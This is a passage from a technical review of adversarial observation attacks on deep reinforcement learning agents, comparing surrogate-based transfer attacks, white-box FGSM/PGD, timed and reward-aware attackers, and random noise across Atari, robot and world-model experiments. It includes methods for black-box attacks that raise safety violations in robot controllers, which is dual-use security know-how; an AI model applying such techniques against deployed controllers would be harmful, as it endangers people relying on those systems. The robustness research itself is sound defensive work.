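Transfer could widen the gap between the number of actions an attack changes and the return the agent loses. Suppose that a DQN agent makes 500 close decisions in an episode, where changing the action reduces the return by 0.01 points, and 50 important ones, where changing it reduces the return by 1 point. If a white-box attack changes all of them, the agent loses 55 points. An attack computed on a surrogate whose gradients align only roughly with the target's is weaker at the same budget, so it will mostly change the close decisions. If it changes 450 of those and 5 of the important ones, it changes 83% as many actions as the white-box attack but causes only 17% of the return loss (9.5 points out of 55).

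## Transferred attacks compared with random noise

Random noise, like a transferred attack, can change an agent's choice between actions it rates almost equally. If the attack changes little else, it might reduce the agent's return no more than noise does. Zhao and colleagues report roughly this result and criticise earlier researchers for not using noise as a baseline. In other experiments, however, noise was harmless at perturbation budgets where adversarial attacks ruined the agent's performance. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how fragile the target agents were and how the attackers obtained their gradients.

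### A surrogate that predicts the agent's moves

The surrogate in this experiment, trained on recordings of the target agent at play, is a sequence-to-sequence model, a type of network common in machine translation. It takes the agent's recent observations, its recent actions and the current observation, and predicts either the next action or the next ten. To decide how much history to include, Zhao and colleagues briefly trained a model for each length up to 50 steps and kept the most accurate one. They report these accuracies for predicting a DQN agent:

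| Game | Next action | Next ten actions | Steps of history (next action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 93% | 83% | 50 |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% | 10 |
| Pong | 97% | 97% | 2 |

The attacker then runs FGSM or PGD on this model to perturb only the current observation, and passes the result to the target. Zhao and colleagues left out the Carlini-Wagner method because it needs many iterations per perturbation and an episode can contain thousands of decisions. They attacked agents trained with DQN, A2C and Rainbow, a version of DQN that combines several later improvements. They compared the attacks with Gaussian noise of the same L2 norm and averaged each result over 20 runs.

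### More changed actions but similar scores

In Cartpole, FGSM and PGD changed the target's action more often than noise did, for all three training algorithms. Zhao and colleagues calculate these rates over all perturbations, not just those that fooled the surrogate, so the rates for the attacks and for noise are directly comparable. But in all three games, FGSM, PGD and noise of the same norm reduced the score by similar amounts. Zhao and colleagues write in their abstract that the attacks often outperform noise only marginally, and in their conclusion that the attacks do not outperform it.

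A Cartpole agent earns a point for every step that the pole stays up, so equal returns mean equally long episodes. If an attack changes more actions than noise does over the same number of steps, and the agent loses the same return, the performance difference identity implies that each action changed by the attack reduces the return by less on average. The attack may mostly change unimportant decisions. The average reduction also falls once an attack has removed all the reward it can, because further changes can't lower the return any more.

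The result is narrower than the paper's conclusion suggests. Zhao and colleagues plot transfer rates only for Cartpole, where a random direction is often fairly close to the gradient. For Space Invaders and Pong, where noise should be much weaker, they report returns but no transfer rates. The similar scores in these games don't show whether the attack changed many actions harmlessly or changed no more actions than noise did. According to the captions, the Atari plots also cover only DQN agents, although the text mentions all three algorithms.

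Results varied widely between runs, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the state in which the attack begins. Their error bars show one standard deviation. With 20 runs per point, two averages must differ by about 0.64 standard deviations to be distinguishable at the usual 5% level, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage of transferred attacks over noise.

The attack also starts late, because the model needs a full history before it can predict. In Cartpole this takes 50 steps, and the agent collects about 50 points in that time, which no attack can remove. If the noise started at the same time, both methods had the same minimum score, which would make strong attacks look more alike. The delay hardly matters in Pong, where the model needs only a few frames.

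The surrogate itself may have been a poor source of gradients. Zhao and colleagues noticed that the attacks became less effective as an episode went on. They suggest that a successful perturbation takes the agent into states missing from the recordings, where the surrogate's predictions are less accurate. The gradients may also be poor in familiar states, because the surrogate receives the agent's recent actions as input. If an agent tends to repeat itself, the surrogate could predict well while relying little on the current frame. Its gradient with respect to that frame would then be a poor guide to how the target responds to it.

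Finally, the agents seem to have been unusually fragile. Zhao and colleagues report that a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail, while the Space Invaders agent needed a norm of at least 4.0. Spread over the 7,056 pixels of the newest frame, a norm of 0.8 is a change of about 0.01 per pixel. If noise of that size was as harmful as the attack, their Pong agent was much more sensitive to noise than the Pong agents in the white-box experiments described below.

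### Changing an action several steps later

Zhao and colleagues also used the ten-step model for a delayed attack. The attacker perturbs one observation to change the action the agent will take several steps later, and leaves every observation in between clean. Perturbations computed on a model of a DQN agent also worked on A2C and Rainbow agents. They worked more often on A2C than on Rainbow, and more often in Space Invaders than in Pong. With an L-infinity budget above 0.7, which is most of the brightness range, success rates were consistently above 70%.

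The agent ends up on a different path through the game, but Zhao and colleagues note that this often does little harm to its score. This is clear evidence that actions can change without much loss of return, but weaker evidence that the attacker controls the later action. Once an early deviation has moved the agent into a different state, a different action may be the right one, and a random disturbance could have the same effect.

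### Noise compared with white-box attacks

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, compared random noise with FGSM on an A3C agent playing Pong. They drew the noise uniformly between 0 and $\beta$, so it could only brighten pixels. The noise had little effect at $\beta = 0.02$ but severely reduced the agent's performance at $\beta = 0.05$. FGSM was already effective at a budget of 0.001.

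The noise had a larger budget than the attack. Uniform noise between 0 and $\beta$ has a root-mean-square size of $\beta/\sqrt{3}$ per pixel, or about 0.012 for $\beta = 0.02$. The agent therefore coped with noise about 12 times as large as an adversarial perturbation that harmed it. However, the attacker had access to the agent's own network, so the experiment doesn't directly test transfer.

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar gap for A2C agents in four Atari games, this time with noise and attacks at the same budget. The last column gives the range of average scores under six white-box attacks, which combine three objectives with either FGSM or ten-step PGD:

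| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | White-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 0.006 | 13,564 | 14,394 | 156 to 437 |
| Pong | 0.008 | 21 | 21 | −21 to −20.8 |
| Space Invaders | 0.014 | 634 | 459 | 109 to 183 |
| BeamRider | 0.014 | 15,222 | 14,939 | 208 to 586 |

In Pong, random noise did not lower the agent's score, but every attack made it lose almost every point. The direction of the perturbation accounts for nearly all of the damage in Pong, Qbert and BeamRider. In Space Invaders, noise lowered the agent's score by 175 points, between a third and two-fifths of the drop under the attacks. To be useful, a surrogate has to reproduce enough of the harmful direction, and these experiments don't show whether a realistic surrogate can.

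Kos and Song also moved a single Pong frame in two directions at once, one adversarial and one random, and mapped the action the agent chose at each point. The map was fragmented, with small movements producing very different actions, and it was still fragmented after they merged actions that have the same effect. Pong's six actions have only three distinct effects (up, down and nothing), so any count of changed actions over all six will include some changes that make no difference to the game.

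They then retrained the agent with either noise or FGSM perturbations added to every frame. Both kinds of retraining made its score more resistant to FGSM, including at strengths not used in retraining, and retraining on FGSM may have helped more. If anything, the map became more fragmented. One map is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agent can learn to protect its return without becoming more consistent in its actions.

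The timing of the perturbation also mattered. Perturbing every tenth frame did little damage. The attack was much more effective when Kos and Song perturbed only frames where the agent's value estimate was above 1.4, although this altered about the same number of frames per episode (120 instead of 125). They could also compute a perturbation every tenth frame and reuse it in between without losing effectiveness. A perturbation can evidently stay harmful for several frames, as Korkmaz's single directions did for whole episodes.

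### Making agents resistant to noise first

In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li trained DQN and PPO agents in Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest, and found that small uniform noise alone significantly reduced the agents' scores. They think this is because Atari frames, unlike photographs, have no natural noise or variation in lighting, so an agent can come to depend on exact pixel values. They dealt with this fragility by changing the target agents.

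Inkawhich and colleagues added uniform noise during training to rule out this fragility as the cause of failures under attack. The resulting agents were more robust to noise and played about as well on clean frames. They ran all their attacks on these agents.

They consider an attacker who can alter the agent's observations but has no access to the game, and so cannot train an agent of its own. It can only eavesdrop. The attacker always receives the observations, and may also intercept the agent's actions, its rewards or both. For each situation there is a proxy, a network that learns a related task and then serves as the surrogate:

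| Proxy | What the attacker intercepts besides observations | What the proxy learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Actions | The agent's next action |
| Assessor | Rewards | The discounted return from the current state |
| Psychic | Nothing | The next frame |

The imitator is the most direct copy of the target's policy. The assessor learns from completed episodes, from which the attacker can work out how much reward followed each observation. The psychic learns about the policy indirectly. In Breakout, for example, predicting where the paddle will be in the next frame requires predicting which way the agent will move it.

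FGSM needs a label, but the assessor and the psychic don't output actions that could serve as one, so Inkawhich and colleagues use the proxy's own prediction plus a small constant. Without the constant, the loss and its gradient would be zero. Raising the loss pushes the prediction away from this label, so an assessor attack lowers the estimated value of the current state, and a psychic attack makes the predicted next frame darker. Neither calculation involves the agent's actions. If the agent still plays badly, the proxy and the agent must respond to some of the same features of the image.

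All three proxies reduced the return of the hardened agents. Inkawhich and colleagues compared them with a surrogate agent trained by a stronger attacker who has access to the game. The imitator did about as much damage as this surrogate in every game. The assessor generally needed a larger budget to match them, perhaps because returns in these games vary so much that they are hard to predict. The psychic was usually less effective than the imitator and the surrogate.

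In Breakout, however, the psychic roughly matched both. Inkawhich and colleagues point out that the ball is almost the only thing there that moves independently of the agent, and its path is predictable. In Seaquest, the fish also move, so a model that predicts the whole frame has to learn much that is unrelated to the agent's choices.

An attacker who intercepts both actions and rewards can also choose when to attack. It predicts the next frame for every possible action, estimates the value of each frame with the assessor, and attacks only when the values differ widely. This did markedly more damage than perturbing random frames, though less than timing the attack with a surrogate trained in the game. The comparison with random frames isolates the effect of timing because both attacks use gradients from the same imitator.

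These experiments are good evidence that a perturbation's direction can transfer and reduce return, but they compare attacks with noise only indirectly. The researchers plot the hardened agents' results under noise and under attack separately, and the attack plots include the return of a random policy but not the return under noise of the same size. Uniform noise is also a weaker disturbance than FGSM within the same L-infinity budget. FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full amount, so the noise's L2 norm is only about 58% as large. The plots also don't show how often actions changed, so it isn't clear whether the imitator was more effective than the psychic because it changed more actions or because it changed more important ones.

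### Why repeating the gradient step did not help

Inkawhich and colleagues expected a momentum version of iterative FGSM to do more damage than single-step FGSM. The momentum version takes several smaller steps and accumulates their gradients, so no single gradient determines the direction. Its inventors designed it partly to improve transfer. Against the hardened agents, it was no more effective than single-step FGSM.

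They attribute this to overfitting. Each extra step fits the perturbation more closely to the proxy, including details that the target doesn't share. The proxies have many such details because they learned different tasks than the target did. Even a proxy trained on the same game with the same algorithm may have them, because two agents that explore differently learn from different data. A single step uses only the broad direction of the gradient, which both networks are more likely to share.

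This is plausible, but iteration can fail to help even without a surrogate. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attackers had the target's own network. FGSM reduced the Qbert score to between 156 and 193, depending on the objective, while ten-step PGD with the same objectives left it between 341 and 437. FGSM was also more damaging in BeamRider for all three objectives.

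One possible reason is that FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed amount, while the steps of an iterative attack can partly cancel and leave some pixels well below that limit. The iterative attack may also reach a higher loss without lowering the agent's score further. Testing the overfitting explanation would require running both attacks on the surrogate and the target, then checking whether the iterative attack lowers the score more than FGSM on the surrogate but not on the target.

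### A direct comparison on safe controllers

A more recent experiment includes noise, transferred attacks and noise-trained targets. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attack controllers trained to earn reward while keeping safety violations rare. They measure harm separately from return, using safety cost, which is roughly the number of steps per episode on which the robot breaks a safety rule, such as a speed limit or a boundary. On a simulated driving task, their attack raised the average safety cost from 0.01 to 11.93, while the return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

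The attacker starts with 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and can practise in a matching environment, but cannot query the target. It trains three models: one that gives high scores to observations unlike the safe recordings, a surrogate policy, and one that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. The attacker then uses 25 gradient steps to find a perturbation that would make the surrogate take an action leading to a high-scoring next observation, and gives the perturbed observation to the target.

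These are the average safety costs for four simulated cars and drones with an L-infinity budget of 0.10:

| Task | No attack | Uniform noise | Transferred attack | Target's gradients, scrambled objective | Target's gradients, real objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 52.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 49.8 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 14.9 | 68.8 |
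| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 267.1 |

The transferred attack was much more harmful than noise on three tasks but about half as harmful as noise on DroneRun. The attack using the target's own gradients did far more damage than noise on DroneRun, so a harmful direction existed that the surrogate's gradients did not reveal. Small differences in the table are unreliable because the transferred attack's averages come from 50 episodes and most of the others from 20.

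As a control, Fan and colleagues scrambled the attack's objective by shuffling the labels that distinguish safe observations from the learner's own. The scrambled attack still pushed the controller in a consistent, calculated direction, but towards a meaningless goal. It usually did somewhat more harm than noise, and always much less than the attack with the real objective. Most of the real attack's extra damage over noise therefore came from aiming at unsafe states rather than from using gradients to disturb the controller.

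Fan and colleagues also tested whether the recordings have to come from the target. They used 11 pairs of independently trained controllers, with one controller in each pair as the donor of the recordings and the other as the target, and tested each pair at three budgets. Attacks built from the donor's recordings caused a higher safety cost than matched noise in 25 of the 33 combinations of pair and budget, compared with 19 for attacks built from the target's own recordings.

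If attacks and noise were equally harmful, attacks would win at least 19 of the 33 combinations by chance about a quarter of the time, and at least 25 about 0.2% of the time. These probabilities overstate the evidence because each pair appears three times, so the combinations aren't independent. Winning 19 isn't convincing evidence that attacks do more harm than noise.

The advantage of using another controller's recordings instead of the target's own may come largely from CarRun, where violations are so rare that the attacker struggled to learn what an unsafe state looks like. The method failed there with the targets' own recordings, but a donor's recordings raised the safety cost from 4.9 to 102.4 for one target and from 0.0 to 129.8 for another. The source of the recordings usually made little difference, as the median ratio between the two kinds of attack was 1.03 across all combinations.

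Fan and colleagues addressed a gap in the work of Inkawhich and colleagues by including targets trained with noise. They attacked three versions of the CarCircle controller that had been hardened by training with adversarial perturbations or uniform noise. Matched noise produced a safety cost of 48 on the ordinary controller and between 0.1 and 15 on the hardened ones. The transferred attack produced a cost of 97 on the ordinary controller and between 65 and 72 on the hardened ones. Hardening thus removed most of the harm from noise but only about a third of the harm from the attack.

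Fan and colleagues repeated the attack on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. They perturbed the 130 numbers that the controller receives after another network has compressed the camera image. With a budget of 0.1, the attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while uniform noise did so in none of 5. Two other attacks using the same surrogate, which only try to change the robot's action as much as possible, succeeded in 10 of 25 runs. When they used the controller's own gradients instead of the surrogate's, changing the action as much as possible drove the robot off the track in all 5 runs.

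### Other kinds of noise

The result of a comparison with noise also depends on the type of noise. Gaussian noise with the same L2 norm as an attack will exceed the attack's L-infinity budget on some pixels, whereas uniform noise within that budget has a smaller L2 norm. Noise that randomly shifts every input by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ matches FGSM in both norms, except for inputs that FGSM does not change.

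In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) used this random-sign noise and four other kinds, including one that drifts slowly from step to step. At each budget, they reported whichever kind reduced the return most. They attacked teams of agents cooperating in 22 tasks, such as collecting food, moving shelves in a warehouse and fighting battles in StarCraft. They also tested an imitation surrogate trained on 5,000 steps.

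Another attack needs no information about the agents beyond the size and limits of their observations. It gives each agent a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$. The patterns for different agents are orthogonal, so they push the agents' observations in unrelated directions, which is meant to make teammates disagree about where things are. In the food and warehouse tasks, this attack consistently did more damage than the most harmful noise, and it often matched the imitation surrogate. In three of the six StarCraft games, it struggled to do significantly better than noise.

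Andam and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the disagreement it causes. Persistence may also help, because a fixed pattern always pushes the same way, while most noise changes at every step and its effects can cancel out. Either way, an imitation that beats ordinary noise may not have learned anything specific about the target's weaknesses. A fixed pattern would be a fairer comparison for an attack that keeps pushing in one direction.

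### Reconciling the results

The target's sensitivity to noise explains a large part of the disagreement. In Fan and colleagues' experiment on CarCircle, the attack was about twice as harmful as noise against the ordinary controller and at least four times as harmful against the hardened ones. The ratio rose because noise did less harm to the hardened controllers, not because the attack did more. Zhao and colleagues attacked agents without such hardening. At least one of these agents failed under very small perturbations, so an attack could do little more harm than noise.

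The source of the gradient also matters. The largest differences between noise and attacks in Atari come from white-box experiments. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, had only a model trained to predict the agent's moves, and their attack altered one frame of the input. The DroneRun results show that a surrogate can do worse than noise even when the target is highly vulnerable to the right perturbation. Researchers therefore cannot infer from the noise comparison that these agents are safe from directed attacks, or from a white-box result that an attacker with a surrogate will do better than noise.

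It is harder to explain why Zhao and colleagues' attacks changed more actions in Cartpole without reducing the return further. The changed actions may have been less important, or the agent may already have lost most of the return it could lose. Inkawhich and colleagues show that transferred perturbations can reduce return in agents hardened against noise, and Fan and colleagues show the same for safety, but neither paper reports how many of the target's actions changed. None of these studies measures how much each changed action reduces performance under an attack or under noise.

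An experiment could separate the two explanations by increasing the noise until it changes the target's action as often as the transferred attack does, then comparing the returns. If the returns were equal, the attack's only advantage would be that it changes more actions for a given budget. If the attack still reduced the return more, it would be changing actions that matter more to the return. The experiment would need both ordinary and noise-hardened agents, and a budget small enough that neither method brings the agent close to its minimum score.

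## Attacks aimed at reward rather than at the next action

FGSM, as Huang and colleagues adapted it to agents, makes the preferred action less likely, regardless of which action replaces it or whether the choice matters at that moment. Return loss is the number of changed actions times the average loss per change, and this attack aims only to increase the number. Other attacks also try to increase the loss per change, and differ mainly in how far into the future they look.

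### Choosing when to strike

One remedy keeps the perturbation as it is and uses it on fewer frames. Lin and colleagues attack only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule as

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a|s) - \min_a \pi(a|s),$$

with an attack whenever $c(s)$ exceeds a threshold. For a DQN, a softmax of the Q-values replaces $\pi$. In Pong, $c$ should be near zero while the ball is far away and much larger just before it reaches the paddle. Lin and colleagues report that attacking about a quarter as often did as much damage as attacking every frame.

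The agent's preference is only a rough guide to how much reward it would lose if its action were changed. A policy network can be very confident in one action when another would do just as well. The rule also compares the best action with the worst, so $c$ is large in a state with two good actions and one terrible one. An untargeted perturbation there may only swap one good action for the other. Some attackers who want to avoid detection reverse the rule and attack only when the Q-values hardly differ, so they can expect to change many actions but do little harm.

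Lin and colleagues have to set the threshold by hand. Li and colleagues instead train a DQN to decide, frame by frame, whether to perturb the target's observation. Its reward is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_s - r_a\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{R_{\text{upper}} - R}{R_{\text{upper}} - R_{\text{lower}}},$$

where $r_s$ is the share of attacks that change the target's action, $r_a$ the share of frames attacked, and $R$ the target's undiscounted score between its upper and lower bounds. The perturbations come from the target's own network. To illustrate the measure, Li and colleagues list three results from Pong, where their agent scored 17.91 without an attack:

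| Frames attacked | Attacks that changed the action | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 100% | −9.38 |
| 15% | 100% | −8.69 |
| 4% | 98% | −11.44 |

The attack that changed the fewest actions did the most damage. If the episodes were about equally long, each action it changed did roughly 15 times as much damage as each one changed by the attack in the top row. Li and colleagues don't say which timing rule produced which row, so the table shows how much timing can matter but not which rule is best.

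### Choosing the worst action

An attacker can also control which action replaces the preferred one. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) define an attack as a perturbation that makes the worst action $a_w$, the one with the lowest Q-value, more likely. They therefore lower $-\log \pi(a_w|s)$ instead of raising $-\log \pi(a^*|s)$. A perturbation can achieve the second aim without the first. If an agent's three actions have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the third is the worst, a perturbation that changes them to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 achieves the FGSM aim but leaves the worst action's probability unchanged.

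Pattanaik and colleagues prove that their objective is optimal under their own definition, meaning that minimising it maximises the probability of the worst action, $a_w$. Maximising this probability minimises return only if the Q-values are accurate, the perturbation makes the agent take that action, and the attacker would gain nothing by planning further ahead.

Their algorithm partly deals with the second condition. It tries perturbations of several lengths along the gradient and keeps the one whose resulting action has the lowest Q-value in the true state. A simpler version tries random noise instead. On cart-pole and mountain car, two small control tasks, the gradient version did the most damage to a double DQN agent, and even the random version did more than the attack of Huang and colleagues. Random search is unusually effective here because the agent observes only four numbers in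 cart-pole and two in mountain car.

The worst-action attack was much less effective in Atari. Sun and colleagues compared it with MinBest, which attacks the agent's preferred action, against DQN agents in seven games. The worst-action attack did more damage than MinBest only in RoadRunner. In Pong, the agent scored 14 points under the worst-action attack and −10 under MinBest.

This is probably because a DQN's worst action is also the one whose Q-value is furthest below that of the preferred action. With budgets between 0.0002 and 0.001, a perturbation can bring the agent much closer to choosing the worst action without changing what it does, and the agent often takes the same action as before. MinBest only has to make the second-ranked action overtake the preferred one. Aiming for the worst action can therefore change fewer actions, and at a small budget the greater harm from each change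 does not seem to make up for this. The Q-values of very bad actions may also be inaccurate, since a trained agent rarely takes them.

### Attackers that learn from the agent's losses

Even a perfect worst-action attack accounts for only one deviation at a time. In the earlier example of a car that drifts off the road in four moves, each of the first three barely lowers the expected return, so an attacker who ranks actions by their Q-values has little reason to prefer them. Sun and colleagues call such attacks myopic, because the most harmful attacker may have to lead the agent gradually into a trap.

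Finding that attacker is itself a reinforcement learning problem. The target's policy is fixed, so an attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker observes the true state $s$, and its action is the false observation $\hat{s} \in B(s)$ that it shows the target. The next state then follows

$$\hat{p}(s'|s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a|\hat{s})\,p(s'|s,a),$$

and the attacker's reward is the target's reward with the sign reversed. By construction, an optimal policy for this problem is the most harmful attacker possible within the budget. Zhang and colleagues noted this in their 2020 paper and trained such attackers in a 2021 follow-up, which Sun and colleagues call SA-RL.

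SA-RL needs no gradients from the target, but its action is as large as the target's observation. For simulated robots this may mean choosing 11 or 17 numbers per step, while for Atari it means choosing a whole image. Sun and colleagues' own attack, PA-AD, avoids this by dividing the work between two parts:

- The director, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, decides how the target's behaviour should change. For a deterministic target in a game with discrete actions, it names the action that the target should take. For a stochastic target, it gives a direction in which to shift the action probabilities.
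- The actor, which involves no learning, uses the target's gradients to find a perturbation within the budget that moves the target as far as possible in that direction.

The director has at most 18 actions to choose from in Atari, so it has far less to learn than SA-RL.

Sun and colleagues prove that, for any fixed policy and any budget, no attacker does more harm than an optimal director paired with an actor that solves its task exactly. This follows because, when the policy changes in a single state, a larger shift in a harmful direction never does less harm than a smaller one. The attacker can therefore always push as far as the budget allows and only has to choose the direction.

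These are the average undiscounted returns of the DQN agents over 1,000 episodes:

| Game | No attack | MinBest | Worst action | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 88 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 14 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 15 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 3,820 | 6,468 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 938 | 1,693 | 256 |
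| Tutankham | 227 | 30 | 88 | 202 | 0 |

PA-AD did the most damage in every game. SA-RL, trained for the same number of steps, did almost none in most of them, although its objective is equally optimal in theory.

The results for simulated robots, averaged over 50 episodes, follow the expected order more closely. The targets are PPO agents, MaxDiff moves the action as far as it can, and the worst-action attack uses a separately learned Q-function:

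| Robot | No attack | Random noise | MaxDiff | Worst action | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

On Walker, MaxDiff reduced the agent's return hardly more than random noise did, while the attacks that took reward into account removed most of it.

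On HalfCheetah, SA-RL reduced the score further than PA-AD, which could not happen, except by chance, if PA-AD had found the most harmful attack. The theorem covers only the best possible director paired with an exact actor. In practice, training may not find the best director, and the actor solves its problem only approximately.

Testing a defence with an attack that ignores reward can also make the defence look much better than it is. Sun and colleagues tested an Ant agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, which aims to keep an agent's actions stable under perturbation. The agent's average reward was 4,292 without an attack and 4,662 under MaxDiff, so that test showed no loss. PA-AD, at the same budget, reduced the average to −1,296.

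### Moving the whole action distribution

More recent attacks don't all aim at reward. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, try to change the policy more thoroughly. When an agent samples its actions at random, an attack that compares one sampled action with another follows a noisy gradient. Their attack, DAPGD, runs PGD on the Bhattacharyya distance between the agent's whole action distributions on the clean and perturbed observations:

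$$J = -\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a|s+\delta)\,\pi(a|s)}\;da .$$

The distance is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less.

The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and targeted TRPO agents driving a simulated car in three navigation tasks. DAPGD reduced the average return from 26.0 to 20.0 in the goal-reaching task, from 42.1 to 33.4 in the circle-driving one, and from 9.1 to 5.4 in the button-pressing one. The strongest of the seven other attacks reduced the returns to 20.3, 33.8 and 6.5. Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD's reductions were on average 18.67% larger than those of the best competitor. Most of that average comes from the button task, where DAPGD's reduction was 45% larger, compared with 7% and 5% in the other two.

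The choice of distance may matter less than the experiment suggests. Duan and colleagues found that the Bhattacharyya distance worked better than the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the button task. But TRPO agents often draw each action component from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. If a perturbation moves the mean of such a distribution by $d$, the Bhattacharyya distance is $d^2/(8\sigma^2)$ and the divergence is $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The distance is always a quarter of the divergence, so an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient would take the same steps with either. The measures can give different attacks only if the perturbation also changes the spread of the actions.

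All the attacks in this comparison used the target's own network, and none took reward into account. DAPGD's gains over ordinary PGD are therefore evidence that it is better at changing actions, but they don't show how it would compare with an attack that also accounts for how much reward the changes lose.

### Agents with a world model

Some agents learn a model of their environment, called a world model. Agents of the Dreamer family compress each camera image into an internal state, carry that state forward from step to step, and learn their policy from futures that the model imagines. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four such agents on ten robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), such as walking and balancing. They compared attacks with different objectives but otherwise the same method:

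- Policy divergence maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's clean and perturbed action distributions.
- Policy entropy makes the agent's choice of action as random as possible.
- Value suppression minimises the critic's estimate of the value of the current state.

Two further objectives disturb the internal state and the model's predictions. All five attacks had access to the target's network. The scores below are averages over a range of budgets, where 1 would mean a perfect score at every budget:

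| Agent and benchmark | Random noise | Policy divergence | Policy entropy | Value suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | 0.873 | 0.587 | 0.468 | 0.497 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, MetaWorld | 0.930 | 0.519 | 0.436 | 0.427 |
| R2-Dreamer, DMC | 0.819 | 0.351 | 0.381 | 0.350 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, DMC | 0.763 | 0.319 | 0.304 | 0.313 |

Value suppression did clearly more damage than policy divergence on the robot-arm tasks and about the same amount on DMC. Across all 80 combinations of agent and task, value suppression was the most harmful objective in 32 and policy divergence in 12. These counts exaggerate the difference between the two, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Policy entropy, which contains no information about reward, was the most harmful in 28.

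Value suppression is also less directly aimed at reward than its name suggests. It alters the image to make the agent's situation appear bad, whereas the worst-action attack tries to induce a bad action directly. The critic doesn't choose the agent's actions, but the attack works because the policy uses the same internal state. An agent that mistakes a good position for a bad one therefore tends to act as if it were in trouble.

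The timing results suggest that an attack loses much of its effect when it skips frames on a fixed schedule. On four DMC tasks, value suppression reduced R2-Dreamer's score to 0.44 when it perturbed every frame, 0.68 when it perturbed every second frame and 0.89 when it perturbed every fourth. Noise on every fourth frame reduced the score to 0.95. Attacking about a quarter of the frames harmed Lin and colleagues' agents as much as attacking every frame, but the attacker chose which frames to perturb. The agents also differ, and Zhang, Tan and colleagues think that regular clean frames let a Dreamer agent correct its internal state.

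Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, report return and the change in the agent's actions side by side. Their attack also lowers the critic's estimate, but searches far fewer directions. They first run PGD on 600 frames of a clean episode and extract the 32 directions that best summarise the resulting perturbations, out of 12,288 possible ones. During the attack they adjust only the 32 coefficients and smooth them over time, so that the perturbation keeps pushing in similar directions. The target is DreamerV3, with an L-infinity budget of 24/255. "Shift" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between clean and perturbed action distributions:

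| Attack | Walker score | Walker shift | Pong score | Pong shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 952 | – | 21 | – |
| MaxDiff | 935 | 0.753 | 7 | 0.155 |
| One fixed pattern | 731 | 1.000 | 18 | 0.098 |
| PA-AD | 787 | 1.350 | 17 | 0.069 |
| Illusory (designed to be hard to detect) | 795 | 1.018 | 16 | 0.138 |
| DAPGD | 773 | 0.775 | 19 | 0.080 |
| CIVA | 704 | 1.130 | 3 | 0.184 |

In Pong, the attacks that shifted the actions most generally did the most damage, with a rank correlation of 0.83. On Walker the correlation was only 0.37. MaxDiff and DAPGD produced nearly the same shift there, but the agent lost 17 points under one and 179 under the other. This could again be partly because the divergence rises when an agent merely becomes more certain. Halving the standard deviation of a normally distributed action, without moving its mean, produces a divergence of 0.81.

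Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested a variant of CIVA that uses the model's prediction of immediate reward instead of the critic's estimate of future return, which isolates the effect of looking further ahead. On Walker, the shift was almost as large (1.054 instead of 1.130), but the agent lost 46 points instead of 248. Another variant, which searched 32 random directions, produced a shift of only 0.058, but the agent still lost 66 points.

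Each figure averages only five episodes, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues give no measure of spread, so the difference between 46 and 66 may be due to chance. The PA-AD results are also hard to reconcile with those of Sun and colleagues, whose attack took every point from a DQN agent in Pong at a budget of 0.0002. DreamerV3 still won by 17 in the Wang, Zhu and colleagues study, at a budget about 470 times as large. World-model agents may be much harder to attack, or this version of PA-AD may have had too little training.

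### What survives transfer

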